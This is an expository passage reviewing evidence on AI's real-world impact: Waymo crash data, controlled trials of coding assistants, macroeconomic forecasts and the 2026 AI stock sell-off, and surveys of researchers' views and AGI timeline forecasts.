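Marcus blamed rare situations, and in his Nautilus essay he describes a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that came upon a person standing in the road holding up a stop sign. The car recognised neither the person, who was partly hidden behind the sign, nor the sign itself, which was not in its usual place at the roadside. The human driver had to take over.

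A made-up example shows why this problem is so hard to solve. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event on the road, each happening once every 10 million miles on average. A car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year. But engineers who have recorded a million miles will have seen only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, and after 10 million miles they will still have missed more than a third. So a car can drive impressively for weeks and still be years away from driving safely without supervision.

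Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has done better than sceptics had reason to expect in 2022. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022. The technology industry group NetChoice says the service provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities, ten times as many rides as two years earlier.

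The best independent evidence on safety is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American car insurers fund. Its researchers could not simply compare crash counts. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore worked in several steps:

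1. They took the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or nothing had really crashed. That left 736 crashes.
2. They kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted. One in which somebody complained of pain and then left did not. About 22% remained.
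3. They divided the number of crashes by the miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so they could do this for no other company. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.
4. They compared the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of about 4. The second step involves judgement, but an error there is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To do so, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 of the roughly 200 crashes that Waymo's cars would have had at the human rate. The advantage varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

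Waymo publishes its own figures, which cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Anyone injured | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The company counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. It takes the figures for human drivers from police records in the areas where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of them. These choices are sensible, and IIHS used its own method and found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%.

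The comparison still has gaps. Waymo's cities get little snow, and the company lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging whether these cars reduce injuries, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. The cars had only about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, too few to estimate reliably how often people die.

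The sceptics were right that companies would miss their dates, and right about why. But Waymo runs a safe driverless service in the places where it operates, despite the rare situations its cars meet. No car can yet drive itself in all conditions, and Waymo's cars depend on expensive sensors, so their record doesn't show that a network with enough video to learn from could drive anywhere. Unlike radiology AI, however, Waymo's system does all of the driver's work on the road.

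### Programming assistants

GitHub launched Copilot in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". In May and June 2022, Sida Peng and colleagues from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT ran the first controlled trial of Copilot, published as *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. That group took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

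The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was also testing its own product. The choice of task is a more important limitation, because a web server is a standard exercise that programmers have published many times, and nobody in the trial had to fit the new code into an old program. The result shows that Copilot could be very useful for that kind of work, and most AI products in 2022 had weaker evidence of their usefulness.

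A later trial, on harder and more typical work, had the opposite result. From February to June 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use them, although they had expected AI to make them faster and still thought afterwards that it had. METR has since followed up this experiment (METR, 2026).

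Programmers' own reports of how much time they save are therefore poor evidence, including the enthusiastic ones that proponents liked to cite. The slowdown was measured only in 16 people, working on code they knew thoroughly with models from early 2025.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If AI halved the working time of five developers and made no difference to five others, the average saving would be 25%. But if the first five refused to join, the experiment would find no saving.

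*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the outside analyst TFD (2026), estimated a 6% speedup from the data that METR did collect, and 12% for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to help a lot. Both figures are probably too low, for the reason that METR gives. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The refusals are a sign that developers find the tools valuable, though the first experiment showed that developers can be wrong about that.

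A little algebra shows how a capable tool can slow down a skilled person. Suppose a task takes a programmer $T$ hours, an AI gets it right with probability $p$, and checking the AI's work takes $c$ hours. A programmer who hands the task over always spends $c$ hours checking and has to do the work by hand whenever the AI has failed. The average time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T, \qquad \text{which is less than } T \text{ only if} \qquad c < pT$$

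If an AI succeeds half the time on a task that would take a person an hour, giving it the task saves time only if checking the result takes less than 30 minutes. The developers in METR's first trial probably knew their code well enough to do tasks quickly themselves, and cared enough about its quality to spend longer checking the AI's work. The same calculation applies to Langlotz's complaint about detection tools.

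The value of $p$ also depends on the kind of task. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of one kind of three-hour task but only 25% of another. Handing the first kind to the AI saves time if checking takes less than two hours and 24 minutes, but handing over the second saves time only if checking takes less than 45 minutes. The same tool can therefore speed up one part of a programmer's week and slow down another. This fits TFD's estimate that the gain was twice as large on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

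The Copilot trial and METR's experiments measured how long programmers took with AI help, so they can't show whether an AI could do the job alone. A better model raises $p$ and saves the programmer more time. But a firm could do without the programmer only if it also had another way to choose the tasks, check the results and deal with failures.

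## Economic predictions and economic data

If AI saves enough working time, productivity, or output per hour of work, should eventually rise in national statistics. In 2021 several proponents predicted economic effects larger than any in history. Sceptics could answer that productivity had grown slowly while deep learning improved fast.

### What a revolution would be in numbers

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. At a growth rate of $g$, an economy doubles in $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years, so the rate makes a great difference:

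| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 4% | 18 years | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |

Even one extra percentage point of annual productivity growth from machine learning would be a great success, roughly matching what computers and the internet added in the United States for a decade from the mid-1990s. But growth often varies by a point from one year to the next, so people could argue for years about whether a revolution of that size was under way.

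Growth of 30% would be obvious. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, calls this "explosive growth" and illustrates it with electrification. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

### Three predictions from 2021

For decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and everything else halving in price every two years. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years.

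Altman expected this because labour is a large part of the cost of most things. A house built by robots from materials they mined themselves would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would also be low if other robots had made them. This cost excludes land, which Altman assumed the buyer already owned. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected land to roughly double in value in a decade.

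Altman also predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries, in the decades after that. Chatbots were reading contracts and answering medical questions well before the five years had passed, and discoveries in mathematics came much sooner than he expected.

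Prices have not fallen as predicted. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists at the US Federal Reserve (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI boom had so far raised American inflation, because data centres need so many memory chips and other parts. This doesn't refute Altman, who tied cheap labour to the arrival of "sufficiently powerful AI" rather than to a date, but it is the opposite of what he led his readers to expect.

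Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was more careful. His argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output $Y$:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

$K$ is the stock of machines, $L$ the number of workers and $A$ the level of technology. The exponents are typical textbook values. Doubling the machines alone multiplies output by $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26, and each further doubling takes twice as many new machines as the last. In Davidson's example, a billion good laptops would make many people more productive, but once there were ten billion, another billion would hardly matter because nobody would be left to use them.

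If AI could do any work that a person can do with a laptop, investors could increase $L$ as well as $K$, and doubling both would double output. The extra wealth would pay for more machines and more AI, without diminishing returns. The AI systems would also have ideas, which would raise $A$ and make AI systems cheaper to build. Davidson thinks a similar loop drove growth for most of history, when ideas about farming made it possible to feed more people, who had more ideas. That loop stopped around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer.

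He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at at least 10%, with a rather unstable central estimate of 25%. He thought stagnation was more likely, at around 40%.

Davidson regarded bottlenecks as one of the strongest objections. If AI does 90% of the work of developing a drug instantly, but the other 10% is clinical trials that take as long as before, development becomes only $1/0.1 = 10$ times faster. If the trials are half the work, it becomes only twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI is. Pinker had raised the same problem about experiments in response to Aaronson's example of a high-speed Einstein.

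In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the same foundation, described AI that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). He argued that innovation depends on human minds, whose number is limited by population growth, whereas PASTA systems could copy themselves and the copies could work on making better and cheaper systems. In *The Most Important Century*, the Cold Takes series that includes the post, he estimated a more than 10% chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. He said that no expert consensus supported or contradicted him, because no field of experts studied the question.

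Davidson and Karnofsky described what would happen once AI could replace people in nearly all the relevant work. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore hardly any evidence against their predictions. The boom in data centres also gives them little support, because people have built that industry in the usual way.

### Why the gains might come late

The economist Chad Syverson gave a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, to an audience in Australia in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. He put charts of progress in image recognition and protein folding next to what he called "the disappointing recent reality" (Syverson, 2022). Australian output per hour had grown by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021. Productivity growth had slowed in 27 of 32 rich countries.

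The simplest explanation is that the new technology was less useful than it looked. Another is that general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, take decades to produce economic benefits. The example economists cite most often is the electrification of factories, which Rinehart (2026) described to the US Senate's banking committee. Before electric motors, a large central engine drove all of a factory's machines through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the whole building. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, factory electrification sped up only after 1914–17.

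Redesigning a factory is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as one. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this distorts productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and ten of the workers spend two years reorganising the work and training their colleagues instead of making goods.

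| Year | Goods made | Value of the reorganisation | Output in the statistics | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0% |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 115 | +28% |

In year 1 the firm seems less productive, although its workers still produced 100 units of value. In year 3 its productivity seems to have risen by 28%, although total output rose by only 15%, from 100 to 115. Part of that 15% is a return on the 20 units the firm had already invested. Measured productivity first dips and then rises too steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

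When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues corrected American data for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) also gave a figure of 11.3% for the end of 2004, so the correction added only about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth between those dates. The slowdown in productivity growth was several times larger, so unmeasured investment explains only part of it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the effect of AI was still small.

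The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because of a few disappointing years. But in those years the figures for a revolution look much like the figures for an expensive failure, so proponents can too easily use the J-curve to defend a failure. A proponent who relies on it has to accept that the upswing must come at some point.

### Two modest forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, estimated the gain directly in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years and multiplied it by the average saving on those tasks:

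$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

That is 0.66% more productivity after a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He got the 4.6% from estimates that AI could help with about a fifth of all tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to use it for about a quarter of those. He based his estimate of the savings on early experiments with AI assistants.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs describe the AI of about 2023. If firms used AI for the whole fifth and saved 30% each time, the gain would be 6% over ten years, or 0.6 points a year. That would be a large effect by ordinary economic standards but far below explosive growth, which this formula can't produce because it leaves out new products and faster research.

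Narayanan and Kapoor, who had studied data leakage in science, made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to important technologies such as electricity and the internet, and by "normal" they meant that people and institutions set the pace of change. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then users change how they work, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals fit this description well, since more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's old sepsis model in 2025.

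Software spreads faster than electric motors did because firms don't need new buildings to use it. But productivity depends on firms reorganising around chatbots, not just using them. Karnofsky's PASTA would be an exception if AI could do the reorganising too.

### The American economy in late 2026

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI has probably contributed little so far. Carollo and colleagues attribute the change mostly to causes that predate generative AI, though they still expect AI to bring large and lasting gains eventually.

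Limited adoption helps explain why the productivity gains haven't come yet. The same economists found that use of AI was rising quickly, but most firms used it only lightly or not at all.

The clearest effect is on construction and equipment. Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, puts spending on data centres and the computers inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend but had raised GDP by only 0.3%.

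Imports account for most of the difference. GDP counts what a country produces, so when a company buys a chip from a foreign supplier, the price is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of the 1.3. The stock market boom also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, and including this brings the effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

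These figures measure the cost of building AI infrastructure. They would be just as high if the data centres turned out to be useless, so they are not evidence for or against the economic claim. Furman excluded the productivity gains from using AI from the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large".

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on the labour market as a whole, but some evidence that AI was affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

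The two findings are compatible because people starting out in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Total employment shows no sign of the mass unemployment Pinker had warned of. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports a November unemployment rate of 4%, the lowest since January 2025, although an economist it quotes attributed the fall mainly to people leaving the workforce.

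### Company revenue and share prices

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American investment in AI infrastructure will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than the country spent during its canal, railway or telecommunications booms. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. They have to borrow or find partners for the rest.

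Revenue is growing from a much lower level. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). That is a large amount for a company that had hardly any sales when it released GPT-3, but it was nearly 20% below the company's target and, according to Xinhua, had barely changed in two months.

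Marcus had predicted trouble of this kind since August 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), posted on 13 November, he recalled warning that every company was training similar models on similar data, so none could keep a lead. He had expected price wars to follow and profits to be hard to find. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have "finally popped". Oracle's shares had lost about 61% since he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. He also expected the chip company Nvidia, which had financed many of its customers, to stop doing so.

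Share prices did fall sharply. In *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, Troise and Veiga (2026) report for the Associated Press that on 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October. Nvidia's shares fell 13.8% that day. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% the day after its stock market launch, the largest ever, but stayed above their launch price.

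Then the market recovered part of the loss. Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, describes the following week as Wall Street's best in more than a year. Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and Nasdaq share indexes were heading for their worst November since 2008. AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December, after news about OpenAI's revenue.

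| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq (more technology companies) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 6,910 | 22,618 |
| 27 November | 7,298 | 24,130 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 24,187 |

Two weeks after the low of 20 November, the S&P 500 was 5.6% higher and the Nasdaq was 6.9% higher, which put the Nasdaq above its level at the start of the year. Shareholders in some AI companies have lost heavily this autumn, but it is too early to say that a bubble has popped in the market as a whole. When the internet bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value over two and a half years.

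The fall also had causes unrelated to how well AI works. Nvidia was in a scandal over the suspected diversion of its chips, which had ended co-founder Jensen Huang's time as chief executive by the time of the Associated Press report. Candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres had also won in the midterm elections.

Marcus's argument about competition is stronger than his reading of the share prices. Prices for AI products have fallen, as he predicted, and profits are still hard to make. But his argument is about who gets the money, and it doesn't follow that the products are of little use.

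### How a bust and a revolution could coexist

Suppose an AI tool saves its users $10 billion a year and costs $2 billion a year to run. A company without competitors could charge almost $10 billion and make a profit of nearly $8 billion. If three rivals offer equally good tools, competition pushes the price down towards $2 billion. The tool still saves $10 billion, but its users now keep most of it and the company's profit almost disappears. Anyone who bought shares expecting profits of $8 billion a year loses most of their money.

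Revenue is a poor measure of usefulness for the same reason, particularly when the cost of a given level of performance is falling by a factor of 13 each year. If a firm pays OpenAI a tenth as much for the same work, the firm is better off even though OpenAI's revenue from it falls.

The internet had a similar history. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 the internet's economic effect would be no greater than the fax machine's. A productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way in the United States when he made the prediction. Investors, however, expected too much, and the Nasdaq did not return to its 2000 peak until 2015. People kept buying things online in the meantime. Anyone who concluded from the crash that the internet had been a fad would have underestimated it as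 Krugman did, though with evidence that seemed stronger than his.

Railway companies that went bankrupt left behind tracks that trains could use for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which goes out of date much faster than a railway. The buildings, power connections and trained models would outlast a crash, but the chips might be worth little by the time demand recovered.

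A bust would probably also slow the technology down, because much of the laboratories' progress depends on computation that they need outside money to pay for. It might do less harm to the rest of the economy. In Furman's simulation, the end of the data-centre boom and the loss of the share-price gains reduce American growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, not enough to cause a recession.

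## What researchers believed, and what shaped their views

The public argument came from a small number of people with blogs, columns or large followings. Between May and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, two surveys asked roughly a thousand other researchers what they thought.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, so GPT-3 affected its researchers more than most. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman, Bowman and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with 32 disputed statements. The scale had no neutral answer, so respondents had to lean one way or the other. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

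The team reported results for the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that condition, so roughly 5% of them took part. They volunteered after seeing an advertisement, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Almost three quarters were academics. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and researchers in China made up 3% of respondents but 9% of members.

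| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should learn more from neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
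| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

The sampling affects some of these figures. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. If the survey had included the same share of Americans as the ACL, and everyone else had answered as the Europeans did, the total would have been about 42% instead of 51%. No plausible correction of this kind would raise the 17% for scaling to a majority.

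The survey also found that 57% saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI, and that 73% thought AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yet 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, meaning that funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, though only 7% agreed without reservation. The ten-year period ends in 2032, and no such fall has happened yet.

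Many respondents combined optimistic and sceptical views. Since 57% saw progress towards AGI and only 17% thought scaling would be enough even for language, at least about 40% must have believed in the progress but not in scaling alone. The answers also imply that at least 40% thought a second industrial revolution plausible but considered most research in their own field dubious. When Michael and colleagues looked for clusters of opinion, the main division, for or against scaling, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the answers.

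Some of the statements were easy to agree with, however. Someone who gave an AI-driven industrial revolution a 10% chance could call it plausible. The team also deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined, so two people who disagreed about whether models could understand language may have expected the same behaviour from them.

### What they thought their colleagues believed

Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed in scaling, almost three times the true figure. This was the largest error in the survey, but it may reflect uncertainty rather than a false picture of the field. People who have no idea tend to pick a number near the middle, which makes the average guess too high for unpopular statements and too low for popular ones. The table shows this pattern.

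Two other questions are more revealing because opinion on them was evenly split, so random guesses would have averaged close to the right answer. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts, which is close to what Marcus and Mitchell wanted. Respondents' average guesses of these percentages were at least 12 points too low, so researchers systematically underestimated their colleagues' support for built-in structure. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error.

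Five out of six NLP respondents agreed with Marcus that scaling existing methods would not be enough, though he often wrote as if the whole field were against him. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of ever-larger models did not represent what researchers thought. That discussion also seems to have exaggerated their gloom, since 89% thought NLP had done the world more good than harm, over 15 points above the share that respondents had guessed.

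Such mistakes can affect what researchers do. A student who wrongly believes that everyone else has given up on linguistics may avoid the subject for fear of how reviewers will respond, which would make the belief look more accurate than it is.

Three years later, most researchers still doubted that scaling would achieve AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would do so. "Current approaches" included far more in 2025 than in 2022, so a similar percentage does not mean that researchers' expectations had stayed the same.

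### Asking for a date

For the other survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2059, a date the group later recalculated as 2060.

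To get one date from many people, the group asked each for three pairs of a year and a probability. It then fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, showing how likely person $i$ thinks it is that such machines will exist by year $t$. The combined date is the year $T$ at which the average of the $n$ curves reaches one half:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(T) = 0.5$$

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. An average can also conceal a lot. Suppose 45 of 100 researchers are certain of 2035 and the other 55 are certain of 2100. The combined date is 2100. If ten researchers switch from 2100 to 2035, the combined date becomes 2035, although the other 90 haven't changed their minds. Real answers are more spread out, so the combined date moves less abruptly in practice.

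In 2016, the combined date had been 2061, so it moved only one year earlier over the six years that produced GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. As a group, the researchers who answered in 2022 did not see those systems as a reason to expect human-level AI much sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast date was now 13 years earlier, at 2047.

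But the date depends heavily on how the question is framed. The surveys asked some respondents when every *occupation*, rather than every task, would become fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined date for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, roughly a lifetime or more after the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked only when full automation would be feasible.

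Changing the form of the question alone made a large difference to the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to give a probability for fixed years put the 50% point for tasks 34 years away, while those asked to give a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

The changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the group kept nearly the same questions. The forecasts for tasks and occupations both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The respondents' record in mathematics is a reason to be cautious about the dates. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

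Critics also suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation did not mention risk, and the group paid people to take part. The median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% both for the whole sample and for respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A committed minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the figure, though the estimate could still be wrong.

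Later surveys did not converge on a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The panel's definition covered only non-physical work, so it should have been easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. In November, however, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027.

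Different definitions can't explain all of this disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive instead of asking people for a date. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which became the best-known forecast of its kind, estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and then when somebody could afford that much.

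Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. One was based on the computation a human brain performs, and another on the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. She weighted the guesses and combined them. She then estimated the growth of "effective computation", which counts better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips.

In simplified form, if the required computation is $R$ times what GPT-3 needed, and effective computation grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait from 2020 is

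$$\text{years} = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a central date in the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own estimate to about 2040. She said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, and less from events in the world.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared the model's predictions with later developments. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation quite well. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and according to Epoch AI's figures they became about 200% more efficient each year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

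Under the formula, if $R$ is a trillion, the wait is 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The choice between biological anchors, which critics found the strangest part of the report, mattered less than the rate. Alexander notes that the high and low guesses roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result.

Cotra had based the 30% mainly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she expected slower progress on a task that nobody could yet measure directly. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger nostalgebraist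 highlighted this at the time.

Updating Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's numbers gives a date of about 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's reasoning was impressively good but her date was about 20 years too late. His judgment of her reasoning is well supported, because anyone can now check the inputs. But AGI by Cotra's standard has not arrived, so her date can only be compared with newer forecasts, and the result depends on which forecasts one chooses. The expert panel's median of 2050, for example, is close to Cotra's original date.

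### What asking more people can and can't do

When many people guess a quantity, their mistakes partly cancel out, but only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each person's date is typically wrong by $\sigma$ years and the errors of any two people have correlation $\rho$. The typical error of the average of $n$ people is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If forecast errors are independent, with $\sigma = 20$ years, the average of 738 forecasts would typically be off by about nine months. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.25, the average would be off by about ten years, and asking a million more people would hardly reduce that. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, so their errors are probably far from independent. Nearly everyone seems to have been too cautious about mathematics.

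A survey is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, or whether more scaling would produce it. The failure tests, scaling measurements and proofs bear on those questions more directly. But surveys can settle the dispute's claims about what experts believed. Three such claims were false in 2022: that NLP researchers generally thought scale was enough, that serious researchers dismissed the whole idea of progress towards AGI, and that nobody who worked on AI was worried about it.

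Surveys can also show that opinion differs between groups in ways that need explaining.

### Employers, old grudges and publicity

In the NLP survey, 74% of respondents (82% of academics and 58% of people in industry) thought private firms had too much influence over the field's direction. Those who thought so also tended to say the field focused too much on scale, and this was the strongest link between answers in different parts of the survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar division when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading laboratories that AI would speed up its own development explosively.

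The surveys can't show which of several possible reasons led laboratory employees to expect a revolution. Money is the most obvious one. Employees may own shares in their laboratory, and its ability to raise billions depends on investors believing in a revolution. But employees also use models that the public hasn't seen, and people who already expected a revolution were probably more likely to take these jobs. Academics have interests too. Few of them can afford to train a model as large as GPT-3, so they would have little to do if progress depended only on size. These incentives are a good reason to check both groups' claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

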